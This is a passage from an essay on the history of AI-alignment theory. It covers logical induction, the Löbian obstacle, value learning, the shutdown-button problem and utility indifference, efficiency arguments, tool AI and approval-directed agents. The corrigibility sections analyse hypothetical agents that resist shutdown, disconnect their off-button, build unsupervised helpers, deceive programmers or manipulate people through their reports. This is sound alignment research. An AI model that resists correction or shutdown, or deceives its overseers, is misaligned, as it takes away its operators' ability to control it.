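The theorems about belief have a similar gap. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from any other truth of arithmetic, including 1 + 1 = 2. Under the laws of probability, a reasoner must be at least as confident of what follows from a statement as of the statement itself. So if φ is true, a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation. By this standard, a person who gives φ a probability of 10% is incoherent, and a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can take their money, even though 10% is the sensible answer for anyone who hasn't calculated it.

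Soares and Fallenstein wanted an account of good reasoning for real machines, which haven't worked out all the consequences of what they know. The agenda's most substantial result came in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016), which kept the idea of a bookmaker but limited how much the bookmaker can compute.

"Logical Induction" models the reasoner as a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the statement on that day. Traders watch the prices and buy or sell while a slow theorem-proving process publishes proofs. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible profits grow without bound. The market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit it. A trader is efficient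 if a program can compute its trades for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Two examples show how this criterion forces prices to be reasonable. Suppose the market keeps pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for later and later digits. A trader who sells one share for each digit collects 30 cents every time and pays out a dollar about one time in ten, making about 20 cents a share on average, indefinitely. A market that no efficient trader can exploit must therefore learn to charge about 10 cents, unless there is some quick way of predicting the digits. Or suppose that a long computation will output either 0 or 1, and the market prices each possibility at 60 cents. Selling both brings in $1.20 and costs at most $1. If the market kept doing this for a series of such computations, a trader could profit without limit, so the market must learn that the two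 prices can't add up to more than a dollar, which it can do long before anyone finishes the computations.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet the criterion. Roughly, the algorithm lists all the efficient traders, gives each a budget that limits its losses, and merges them into a single trading firm. Each day the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm can make almost no money however the unsettled statements turn out. Such prices always exist because the traders have to adjust their orders smoothly as prices change. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that every reasoner that meets the criterion has many good properties. Its probabilities converge, and their limits obey the ordinary laws of probability. It learns what its own current probabilities are without running into paradoxes of self-reference, and it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present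 ones.

They acknowledged that the guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and called the account "ultimately impractical" because the algorithm uses its resources so badly. The algorithm also makes no decisions, even about what to think about next.

The study of logical uncertainty doesn't require assuming a utility maximizer, although it is the topic that the coherence tradition influenced most directly. Garrabrant and colleagues described their criterion as a weaker form of the "no Dutch book" condition. Omohundro had argued that machines would stop being exploitable, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues made resistance to exploitation part of the definition of a good reasoner and worked out what followed.

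### Trusting a smarter successor

The 2012 workshop had been about the remaining HRAD topic, which MIRI called Vingean reflection after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. A machine building a smarter machine can't check in advance everything the new one will do. If it could, the new one wouldn't be smarter. In the Stanford talk, Yudkowsky compared this to watching a chess program play a person. Predicting the program's moves would require playing as well as it does, but anyone can predict that it will win. The problem is how a machine could be confident in the outcome of its successor's actions without predicting each one, and certain enough to stake everything on it.

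MIRI began with agents that rely on formal proof, because people already use formal methods when they need very high reliability. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, in some mathematical system T, that the action serves its goal. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. It would like to argue that the successor will act only on a proof, that whatever T proves is true, and so that whatever the successor does will serve the goal. The middle step fails. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that, for any statement P,

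if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P

T can prove that a statement is true if T proves it only when T can already prove the statement itself. If T could do this for every statement, it would prove everything, including falsehoods. So before trusting the successor, the agent would have to prove for itself that each of the successor's actions was good, which it can't do. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle.

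A stronger system can prove that T is reliable, but an agent that relies on this approach can trust only successors with weaker mathematics than its own. Those successors face the same limit, so the mathematics weakens with each generation, which is a strange result for a theory of self-improvement. Yudkowsky called it "a dumb kind of obstacle to run into" and suspected that a textbook from 200 years in the future would resolve it in one line.

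Löb's theorem was more helpful in the prisoner's dilemma. Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied programs that can read each other's source code. One program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and it does not maximize anything. When two such programs play each other, each one's choice depends on the other's, but Löb's theorem guarantees that each finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

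The obstacle doesn't depend on maximization either. The agent needs only a standard that its actions must meet, which could be "good enough" rather than "best". It is more doubtful whether the obstacle matters to machines that don't demand proofs. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that many of the difficulties carried over to early attempts at probabilistic logic. However, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their own properties, but *Understanding Trust* sketches some results of this kind for expected-utility maximizers. So the maximizer entered the problem later, as one model among several. The original demand for proof makes most sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky in 2008, expects a long chain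 of rewrites.

### Learning what to value

An agent that met all these standards would still need good goals. Soares and Fallenstein thought it implausible, if not impossible, to write out everything its operators intend. They proposed that it learn values from training data, much as a program learns to recognize cats in photographs. This was a considerable change from two years earlier, when Muehlhauser and Helm had demanded explicit goals.

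Soares and Fallenstein expected the data to mislead the machine. If the examples labelled "good" show happy people and those labelled "bad" show people suffering, the simplest lesson might be that humans value human-shaped things with happy expressions, and the machine might build many smiling mechanical dolls. A smarter machine would understand that nobody meant this, but it might build the dolls anyway, just as people use contraceptives even though they know that natural selection made sex pleasant because it leads to reproduction. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted the machine to notice what its examples leave open and ask about it. For instance, it might ask whether the human-shaped things need to be human, but it should not ask about irrelevant details such as whether there is a breeze.

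Work on value learning uses a maximizer as a convenient model of the human rather than of the machine. In inverse reinforcement learning, one of the methods they considered a good start, a program watches people act and works out what reward they would have to be maximizing. Real people don't consistently maximize any reward. The machine needs to act on the values it learns, but learning them doesn't require it to act as a maximizer.

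### The shutdown button

Work on corrigibility made the maximizer the central problem. In the workshop paper *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong asked for a machine that would let its programmers alter it or turn it off and wouldn't deceive them. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report the fault, and any new machines it builds should be correctable too. As Omohundro had argued, an agent with almost any goal has, by default, a reason to do the opposite.

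They rejected two quick fixes. The first was to penalize deception in the agent's utility function. The agent would still benefit from misleading its programmers, so it would look for ways to do so that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. The second was to make the agent uncertain about its goal and let it learn from people. But if the programmers tell it to find out what gives humans the most inner satisfaction, it may find out which drugs do so, and resist anyone who tries to stop it from handing them out. The agent would be uncertain about what satisfies humans most but not about whether to pursue that, so it wouldn't correct the programmers' mistake in choosing that goal.

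Soares and colleagues then reduced the problem to a single button. The agent takes an action, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts once more. The programmers have an imperfect utility function U_N for normal operation, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into one function U whose maximizer would

- shut down if the programmers press the button,
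- not try to prevent them from pressing it,
- not press it itself or get them to press it,
- build other machines only if they obey the button too, and
- otherwise do its normal job.

Yudkowsky's Stanford talk uses the example of a robot filling a cauldron. Let U_N be 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, and let U_S be 1 if the robot has shut down and 0 if it hasn't. The obvious way to combine them is to use U_N if nobody presses the shutdown button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot can fill the cauldron with probability 0.99 and can shut down without fail. Its expected utility is then 0.99 if nobody presses the button and 1 if somebody does, so it has an incentive to get the button pressed. It might press the button itself or frighten the programmers into pressing it. If shutting down gave a utility below 0.99, the robot would try to keep them away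 from the button instead.

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) starts with a person who has a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it misbehaves. The AI could take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed adjusting the AI's utilities so that it wouldn't care whether the explosion happened. For the cauldron robot, this means subtracting 0.01 from the utility of shutting down. Both cases are then worth 0.99, so the robot gains nothing by influencing the button.

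The adjustment can't stay at 0.01, though. An agent that started out indifferent and then won the lottery, in Soares and colleagues' example, would have more to lose from a shutdown and would start to resist. They therefore recalculated the correction for each first action a that the agent might take:

f(a) = E[U_N if nobody presses, given a] − E[U_S if somebody presses, given a]

When somebody presses the button, the agent gets U_S + f(a). The expected value of U_S cancels out, leaving the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed it. So the agent won't give up any utility to change the probability of a press.

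The robot also has no incentive to keep the button working. Suppose maintaining the wire to the button takes a little time, which lowers the chance of filling the cauldron from 0.99 to 0.989. The robot could disconnect the wire instead, and then it wouldn't shut down when somebody pressed the button.

| | Maintain the button | Disconnect it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected U_N if nobody presses | 0.989 | 0.990 |
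| Expected U_S if somebody presses | 1 | 0 |
| Correction f | −0.011 | +0.990 |
| Corrected total if somebody presses | 0.989 | 0.990 |

Disconnecting the wire is better by 0.001 in both cases, so the robot disconnects it, however likely a press is. Losing the ability to shut down would otherwise lower its utility by a whole unit, but the correction adds that unit back. For the same reason, the robot would build helper robots that ignore the button if obedient ones took any more effort. If the correction were fixed at −0.01, the robot would instead maintain the wire as long as it thought the chance of a press was above about one in a thousand. But it would go back to caring about the button whenever its prospects changed. This method can produce an agent that stays indifferent to the button or one that keeps it working, but not both.

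Soares and colleagues found another flaw. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the unpressed case is worth 10, and the correction raises the pressed case to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, as if shutting down after bad news could prevent it. The researchers suggested that a better theory of counterfactuals might fix this, which would make the shutdown problem depend partly on decision theory research. They thought the disconnected button would be harder to fix. Armstrong's version of the technique avoids that failure, but the agent still acts on false beliefs and accepts bad gambles.

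Yudkowsky described another attempt in the talk, in which the designers look for a policy that is optimal given how likely that policy makes a press. Often no such policy exists, because adopting the best policy for one probability changes the probability. In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind also adapted the idea to reinforcement learners that people interrupt during training, but the original problem stayed open.

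The shutdown problem, as stated, is the only topic on the agenda that assumes a maximizer outright. Soares and colleagues defined rational agents as von Neumann–Morgenstern agents, and each of their requirements is a condition on a utility function. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* presents their results as direct consequences of expected-utility maximization, with no special assumptions about shutdown. The robot disconnects its button over a difference of 0.001 only because it won't give up even a little expected utility. A robot that regarded 0.989 and 0.99 as equally good would have no reason to disconnect the button, though this alone wouldn't give it a reason to do the maintenance. The underlying worry, that a machine with a goal will resist being turned off, requires much weaker assumptions than the axioms. Soares and colleagues raised the possibility of "abandoning the utility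 maximization framework entirely", but they couldn't yet say what would replace it. Some designs proposed from 2023 onwards keep most of the framework and drop only the completeness axiom.

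## 2015 to 2016: The argument from being "efficient relative to us"

The mathematics of the shutdown button matters most if real machines will resemble maximizers. Yudkowsky gave his fullest reason to expect this in a group of Arbital articles and in the Stanford talk of 5 May 2016. Omohundro had relied on a machine that inspects and repairs itself, but Yudkowsky compared the machine with the people watching it. If a person can predict one of its mistakes, he reasoned, a much more capable machine can predict it too. The argument doesn't require the machine to be perfectly rational.

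### Errors that nobody can predict

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines two kinds of efficiency, both relative to an observer and a domain, such as chess or share prices.

An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong. A superintelligent machine may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. But you shouldn't be able to say beforehand that its estimate will be 10% too high, because the machine could follow the same reasoning and lower its estimate. If the machine's estimate of a quantity X is e, and E stands for an average over your own probabilities, then

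E[X | the machine estimates e] = e

You have no reason to adjust the machine's estimate of X up or down, even though you may be very unsure about X and the machine may be badly wrong.

Yudkowsky based this idea of efficiency on the short-term prices of heavily traded shares. He thought that anyone who claims to reliably predict 10% moves in the share prices of large American companies over a month is mistaken. Markets can be wrong, and prices sometimes fall sharply, but people can't reliably say when. He proposed being at least as suspicious of a claim to out-guess an efficient AI as a believer in efficient markets would be of an uncle who boasts about his profits on General Motors.

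Instrumental efficiency concerns strategies. An agent has it relative to you if its strategy always does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best one you can think of. If U is the agent's utility function, s is its strategy and H is the set of strategies that you can think of, then

E[U | s] ≥ E[U | h] for every h in H

An optimal agent would meet this condition for every possible strategy, which is much harder.

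A modern chess program is efficient relative to an ordinary player. If it makes a move that looks like a blunder, the player should conclude that the move is better than it looks. Yudkowsky did not extend this to all human players, since a strong one might still find a better move. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* puts computer chess at around the efficient level in 2016, because teams of humans and programs were starting to lose to programs playing alone, though the page marks this as needing a citation. An AI can be far stronger than people without being efficient, if it has odd weak spots where human masters can see that its moves are wrong.

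Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody knew of any instrumentally efficient agent outside very limited domains. Markets set prices, but nobody can spend $100 million on a market and get a thorium reactor design at least as good as any a person could propose. Companies aren't instrumentally efficient either, since a company's share price often rises when it fires a chief executive whose failings investors had recognized for years.

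An investor who notices that a share is too cheap can profit by buying it, which pushes the price up. But the investor has no similar way to profit from correcting bad management at the company, so the bad management continues. Share prices are hard to beat because investors who find errors in them correct those errors by trading. An argument that AI will be hard to beat needs a similar mechanism by which errors are corrected once someone finds them.

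### From predictable losses to a maximizer

Yudkowsky applied the idea to coherence in the Arbital article *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. Its argument has roughly these steps:

1. Agents that violate the coherence rules behave in ways that leave them worse off than some alternative would, like the taxi rider and the Allais player.
2. An AI powerful enough to decide humanity's future will have gone through strong and general optimization.
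3. Such optimization removes losing behaviour when a better alternative is cheap to find.
4. If humans can predict a violation, the AI can find it cheaply. If the violation is large enough for humans to care about, it costs the AI enough to be worth fixing.
5. So humans should not expect to predict any large, specific violation by such an AI.
6. If humans can't predict specific violations, they should reason about the AI as though it were coherent, and therefore as an expected-utility maximizer.

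"Optimization" here means anything that keeps favouring better performance. Programmers might see their AI paying for circular taxi rides and fix it. A learning algorithm might reinforce cheaper behaviour, or the AI might notice the bill. Nobody has to know a coherence theorem for this to happen, but someone or something has to react to the lost money. Grace (2021), in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, added another route to coherence, in which coherent agents may have an advantage over incoherent ones.

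All of these mechanisms need a way to measure losses. The taxi trip is a loss only if the rider also cares about money, and the Arbital article assumes that the rider does. The definition of instrumental efficiency requires even more, because it compares strategies by the agent's own utility. An agent whose preferences were circular throughout would have no best strategy to compare its choices with. So efficiency can't show that an agent has a utility function. It describes how well an agent pursues preferences that are already orderly enough to rank its strategies. That order has to come from somewhere else, such as a reward signal in training.

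Yudkowsky gave the premise about strong optimization a probability of 75%. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, last edited in December 2015, gives two reasons for it, either of which would be enough. Every practical way of making a powerful AI may involve heavy optimization, or a powerful AI may later optimize itself. The exception would be an AI that gets its power from running known algorithms with a great deal of computing, and whose makers somehow stop it from modifying itself or building other agents. Yudkowsky thought stopping the AI from optimizing itself would be harder than avoiding heavy optimization beforehand.

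It isn't clear what this exception covers. A well-known algorithm for finding the shortest route may already be about as good as such algorithms get, and training a neural network by a known method is itself a long process of optimization. It seems more useful to ask whether the optimization ever penalized the particular incoherence. The Arbital article also allows that some form of optimization might be strong enough to produce a very capable AI and still be certain to miss one kind of incoherence. For the flaw to last, the AI itself would also have to tolerate it rather than remove it later.

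The philosopher Adam Bales argued in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that optimization would often leave incoherence in place because it does little harm. He gives the example of a company board with three members. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member can have a consistent ranking, but a board that decides by majority vote has circular preferences. Many boards vote this way even though companies face harsh competition.

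Bales also weighed the benefits of becoming unexploitable against the effort required. Like Bostrom, he pointed out that incoherence does little harm if nobody is in a position to exploit it. A swindler who could exploit it could probably lie to the AI instead. The effort spent on making the AI consistent could also have gone into teaching it about finance, which would protect it from more common ways of losing money.

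An incoherent AI might even have a reason not to build a coherent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, while its coherent successor prefers A to C. The successor would be willing to pay to swap C for A, even though the first AI prefers C.

Bales concluded that AI probably won't be fully immune to exploitation, but accepted that optimization may push it in that direction, especially in situations it often encounters. Perhaps it would be immune only to tricks that humans can use, a version of the claim that Bales credited to Yudkowsky. Much of this criticism therefore applies to a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's. The board is a more direct problem for him, because anyone can predict the cycle and competition hasn't removed it. Yudkowsky could reply that companies aren't efficient and that a superintelligent AI would be under more pressure than any board. That may be true,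 but he would have to give up the idea that a flaw is worth fixing just because humans would find it worth noticing.

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted that greater intelligence brings greater coherence. Humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they pursue inconsistent and changing goals and often sabotage themselves. When large language models behave unexpectedly, they usually do something poorly thought out that depends on small details of the prompt, and rarely pursue a clear goal of their own instead of their instructions. Neither humans nor the models of 2023 were efficient in Yudkowsky's sense, so these observations don't refute him, but they do count against assuming that coherence rises steadily on the way to efficiency. One reason it might not, Bales suggested, is that a more intelligent agent can have finer-grained preferences about a more detailed picture of the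 world, and so has more to keep consistent.

### Seeing a mistake and fixing it

The step from "humans can predict it" to "the AI will have removed it" is the most distinctive part of the argument. A reader of the efficiency article condensed it into a proof. Suppose a superintelligent AI corrects every bias it knows about and is better than humans at predicting the remaining errors in its own predictions. Then if humans can predict one of its errors, so can the AI, which will already have corrected it.

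The proof is valid, but both assumptions are strong. A person can know that their projects always take longer than planned and still plan badly the next time. A machine could have similar trouble if the part that notices an error doesn't control the part that makes it. A machine that is better than people at most predictions also may not be better at predicting itself, just as a friend can sometimes see a person's blind spot because the friend doesn't share it. Yudkowsky's definition of full efficiency rules out such blind spots relative to all of humanity, in every domain, but a machine could be extremely powerful long before it met that standard.

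### Appearing coherent

The article's title includes the word "appear" because perfect coherence would take too much computing power for any real machine. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that is asked how likely a mathematical theorem is to be true and answers 40%. Moments later, it is asked how likely it is that the theorem and a lemma that helps to prove it are both true. The question draws the AI's attention to the lemma, it sees how a proof might go, and it answers 60%. These answers are inconsistent, because two statements can't be more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. The AI never held both opinions at the same time, but a person who wrote down its answers could point out the inconsistency.

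Yudkowsky saw two ways to save the claim. The first was that some theory of rationality for limited reasoners, including an account of logical uncertainty, might describe rules that advanced AI strictly obeys. He found this plausible but said it left a large gap, since nobody had the theory. ("Logical Induction", a paper on logical uncertainty, appeared in September 2016.) The second was to claim only that humans won't be able to predict any large violation in advance, and he wanted any practical conclusions to rest on this weaker claim.

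This claim is about human forecasts and implies very little about what goes on inside the machine. A machine could contain a mess of special-purpose rules and still never make a mistake that people could see coming. Arbital encourages readers to ignore the inside and imagine a paperclip maximizer as a time machine that always produces whichever output leads to the most paperclips, rather than as a mind. Years later, in a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo quoted in *Agency and Coherence*, Yudkowsky made a bolder claim. He described a powerful system as an "imperfect bounded shadow" of a higher structure, utility, and said that its power comes from its coherence. The 2015 argument doesn't establish this claim about why the machine works.

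The last step goes from being unable to predict a violation of coherence to treating the AI as coherent. Similarly, an investor who has no idea whether a $50 share is worth $40 or $60 should estimate its value at $50. Someone who can't say how an AI will depart from coherence won't forecast any better by assuming a particular departure. Yudkowsky described the step as implicit and said he knew of no relevant case where it would fail, though such a case would leave a loophole in the argument.

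Treating the AI as coherent may give the best single forecast, but a safety plan has to work even if that forecast is wrong, just as an engineer who can't predict the wind's direction still has to design a bridge for wind.

The forecast also needs to specify what the AI wants. Arbital uses a paperclip maximizer to show how to argue from efficiency. Suppose someone says that the machine will follow plan X and make a million paperclips, and you can think of a plan Y that would make two million. You can be fairly confident that the machine won't follow X, unless Y has a hidden flaw or X is better than it looks. You can't be confident that it will follow Y, because it may have thought of something better still. This argument depends on knowing that the machine wants paperclips. If nobody knows its goal, an action that looks wasteful might be a clever step towards a familiar goal or a simple step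 towards a strange one. From 2018, Rohin Shah and others built a broader objection on this ambiguity.

Yudkowsky listed other limits to the argument. Some incoherences might do an AI no damage, so it wouldn't spend even a tiny amount of computing power to remove them. For example, a machine might have circular preferences among three shades of paint but never give up anything to change the colour. People could predict these preferences but couldn't exploit them to make the machine lose anything. He also thought it highly probable that the argument doesn't apply to at least some possible designs for a mind. There might even be something better than probability theory and decision theory that counts as incoherent by their standards, since humans haven't been looking for very long.

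So he warned that coherence shouldn't be a "load bearing premise" of a plan for safe AI unless the plan has other safeguards. If safety ever required an incoherent AI, he thought building one might be possible but difficult. Its makers would have to resist the pressures of their own development process and any pressure from the AI to change itself or the agents it creates.

### Utility functions instead of Q-learning

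The Stanford talk left out most of these qualifications. Yudkowsky began with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. The computer scientist Peter Norvig had observed that the other two laws would then never matter, because there is always some tiny chance that somebody will come to harm. Yudkowsky told the audience that the basic reason to rule out the three laws was that they aren't a utility function.

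Asimov's robot is an awkward first example for an argument about exploitation. A robot that puts preventing harm strictly above everything else can satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. It violates only continuity, the one axiom that no true money pump supports. People have a good reason to reject the robot, because it would never get any work done, but that is an objection to its priorities and doesn't show that it can be exploited.

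The talk then covered the taxis, the hospital budget and the Allais gambles before turning to the preference for utility functions over Q-learning and "other forms of policy reinforcement". Yudkowsky's reason was that advanced agents will act as if they had consistent utility functions once they have lost most of their self-destructive behaviour. In the notes to the talk, Yudkowsky (2016, *The AI Alignment Problem*) described the arguments for having a utility function as standard and pointed to an AI textbook. But a textbook argument about how an agent should choose doesn't show that future machines will choose that way. That conclusion needs the premises about optimization, which the talk reduces to the condition that the agents are "sufficiently advanced". Losing most self-destructive behaviour is also not enough, because the theorem applies only to agents with no violations.

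Like Omohundro's argument, the talk assumes that the AI already has goals. Its opening limits the subject to machines that make good decisions to serve whatever goals their makers programmed into them. In the discussion under Grace's essay, Shah said that listeners could easily miss this assumption and that the talk gives the impression that superintelligence alone implies goals.

To see what the contrast with Q-learning involves, it helps to know how the method works. The program keeps a number Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a, which estimates the total reward it can expect if it takes that action and then acts well. After each step it adjusts the estimate:

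new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

r is the reward the program just received, s′ is the situation it reached, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The number α controls how fast it learns, and γ, which is between 0 and 1, controls how much less it values a reward for each step of delay. In a small enough world, with enough practice and a suitable α, the estimates approach the true values. A program that then always picks the action with the highest value maximizes expected reward, with later rewards discounted.

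Like any agent that maximizes expected reward, a fully successful Q-learner is an expected-utility maximizer. A researcher can describe its finished behaviour with a utility function and also describe how Q-learning produced that behaviour, and the second description can help explain the first. Suppose an agent can have 1 unit of reward now or 2 units in ten steps' time. If the training program sets the discount factor γ to 0.9, the later reward is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.70, so the agent takes the single unit now. If γ is 0.99, the later reward is worth about 1.81, so the agent waits. Both agents are coherent, but changing this one setting changes what the agent will give up for later reward, which matters to anyone worried that a machine will resist shutdown in order to achieve something later.

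Designers can choose γ, but they may have much less control over which goal a system learns from its reward. Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever its camera shows a full cauldron. It might learn to prefer full cauldrons, or it might learn to prefer pictures of full cauldrons. Robots with these two preferences would behave alike until one had the chance to hold a photograph in front of the lens. Both could satisfy all four axioms. Which preference the robot learns depends on the details of its training, which the coherence theorems don't address.

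Yudkowsky raised this problem near the end of the talk. Modern learning algorithms work from sensory data, he said, whereas designers want an AI to care about the causes of what it senses. MIRI had only "relatively recently" begun to study what would happen if advanced AI resembled modern machine learning, partly because those algorithms had started to look more formidable. So the talk contains a reason to study training methods alongside utility functions. Its coherence argument supports using utility functions to work out what an advanced agent would do, given its goals, but gives no reason to set learning algorithms aside when asking which goals the agent will have.

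Ngo made a related point in 2021 by comparing utilities to "health points", which measure how close a video game character is to death. A similar number might help real doctors decide which patient to treat first, but it would be a bad guide for designing an artificial liver, which requires knowledge of cells and metabolism. Ngo thought that people who rely on coherence theorems to design AI in terms of utilities make the same mistake as a doctor who tries to build the liver with the most health points.

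### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, who was developing a different approach to safe AI based on imitating human judgment, objected to the idea of efficiency in a comment on the Arbital article. He wrote that efficiency was sufficient for many interesting things to happen but necessary for almost none of them, and that he had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that depended on it. Being epistemically efficient relative to people means roughly being smarter than them in every way, while most discussions concern systems that are smarter in some ways. He saw no qualitative change in the safety problem when a system becomes smarter in every way.

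He added that assuming an AI is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier. An AI that made no predictable errors about anything would make none about what its operators want or how they will react. A system that is brilliant at engineering but poor at understanding people could misread its instructions in ways a child wouldn't. Christiano was willing to assume, at least as a first step, that an AI was epistemically efficient relative to an average college graduate.

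Yudkowsky replied that efficiency is a very plausible result of enough raw cognitive power, and that market prices and game-playing programs were already understandable precedents for it. He added that it gives a short answer to people who predict that a very intelligent AI will follow one plan when they can think of a better one themselves. He agreed that efficiency is a very powerful property and "often overpowered as an assumption" for the conclusion at hand. But he thought an AI that is efficient in no domain is irrelevant, since it presumably can't even play superhuman chess.

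That last reply is weaker than the coherence argument requires. A program can be efficient at chess even if nothing has made its choices consistent outside chess. The conclusion covers an AI's behaviour in general only if the AI is efficient wherever an incoherence might show up, and Christiano was asking about AI that doesn't meet that condition.

Yudkowsky's own account of danger doesn't require efficiency either. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls efficiency relative to human civilization a sufficient, but not necessary, condition for an AI to see why resources or survival would help it. To resist its off-switch, an AI needs to know that it has one and be able to plan across domains towards its goals. It could do both and still make mistakes that people can predict. A commenter on that article, apparently Christiano again, complained that Yudkowsky moved back and forth between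 extremely powerful agents and agents of intermediate power, which are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. The coherence argument is strongest for the extremely powerful agents, but people would have to make their first attempts at control on the intermediate ones, whose incoherences they might still be able to predict.

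## 2012 to 2019: Proposals for AI that does not maximize, and why MIRI doubted them

Between 2012 and 2019, several people proposed ways to build an AI that never searches for the best way to bring about an outcome. Such an AI might avoid much of the danger that Omohundro and Yudkowsky described, however capable it was. MIRI's researchers worked on some of these proposals themselves but doubted most of them. They seldom objected that such an AI would be incoherent.

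### Tool AI

People had repeatedly asked GiveWell, an organization that evaluates charities, about the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), GiveWell's co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky, explained why he didn't recommend it. One of his main objections was that the institute assumed a powerful AI would be an agent with a utility function and ignored the possibility that it could be a "tool".

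Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and leaves the driver to follow it or ask for another. In his account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely effects and the other options that scored well. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all modern software, and saw no reason why more intelligent software should be different.

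He granted that one could fit a utility function to what Google Maps does, "as to any set of actions", but said that no such function drives the program. He also objected that Omohundro had defined an AI as a system with goals, which assumed the point in dispute. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, read a draft and agreed that the institute had not written a clear answer to the point about tools.

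Yudkowsky answered within six weeks in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), without appealing to coherence. His main complaint was that "just make suggestions" didn't specify a design. A planner for general problems would have to work out what its user wants, predict the effects of plans, find good plans without checking every possible one, and explain them. Nobody knew how to build any of these parts. Explaining a plan was harder than it sounded, since Deep Blue's full reason for a chess move is a tree of billions of positions.

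The designers might then tell the machine to choose plans that people will understand. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that the patient will soon die whatever happens. The patient believes it and commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost. The machine only displayed a report, but it chose the report for its effects on the reader.

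Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally gives advice rather than acting on its own. A car doesn't ask its driver before changing the fuel mix, and trading programs place orders in microseconds, because the delay of waiting for a person would outweigh the benefit of the advice. He allowed that a planner that only advises might be the best strategy, but he thought building one safely would need almost the same researchers and insights as building an agent.

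In the comments, Karnofsky proposed a test case in which programmers with a workable version of AIXI have it compute the best policy and print it in readable form, question the program about the policy's effects, and act only when satisfied. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could interpret the programs behind AIXI's predictions, so there would be nothing readable to print. Karnofsky replied that developers regularly build usable interfaces to calculations they couldn't follow directly. Yudkowsky doubted this and pointed to the winning entry for the Netflix Prize for film recommendations, which blended 107 algorithms. His objection applies more strongly to neural networks, but it is a reason to study how those networks work and gives no special support to a theory of ideal agents.

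Another objection to tools concerns competition. Gwern Branwen, who was not part of MIRI, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would be less intelligent and less valuable than agents, which can act for themselves and learn how to learn. Karnofsky had already considered a race for power, and answered that a programmer reckless enough to release an untested agent would be unlikely to apply the institute's safety theory either.

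*Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023) credits Karnofsky with a relatively concrete prediction, which had come half true by 2026. Tools were separable from agents, as he had expected, but people built both. Companies offered the same language models as assistants that answer questions and as agents that carry out long tasks.

### Asking what a person would approve of

In 2014 Christiano proposed what he called approval-directed behaviour. The AI estimates how highly a particular person would rate each action if they considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

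Arthur won't play a brilliant chess move whose point Hugh could never see, so its decisions are limited by whichever of the two is weaker. In return, Christiano expected mistakes to be milder. If Hugh is tired and rates carelessly, Arthur does sloppy work and Hugh notices, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the error. Hugh can also approve changes to Arthur's own decision procedure, so the designers need not get it right at the start.

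In an example of Christiano's, Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Hugh should instead rate the detour almost as highly as crossing when the bridge is sound, say 0.999 against 1, and rate crossing 0 when it isn't. The detour then has an expected rating of about 0.999, and Arthur takes it.

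So the gaps between ratings have to reflect how much risk is acceptable, just as the gaps between utilities do. An approval-directed agent still maximizes the expected value of a number, and the coherence theorems are no objection to it. But Hugh rates an action in advance, while an agent with a goal scores the action's eventual results. Arthur gains nothing by manipulating Hugh unless Hugh would approve of the manipulation.

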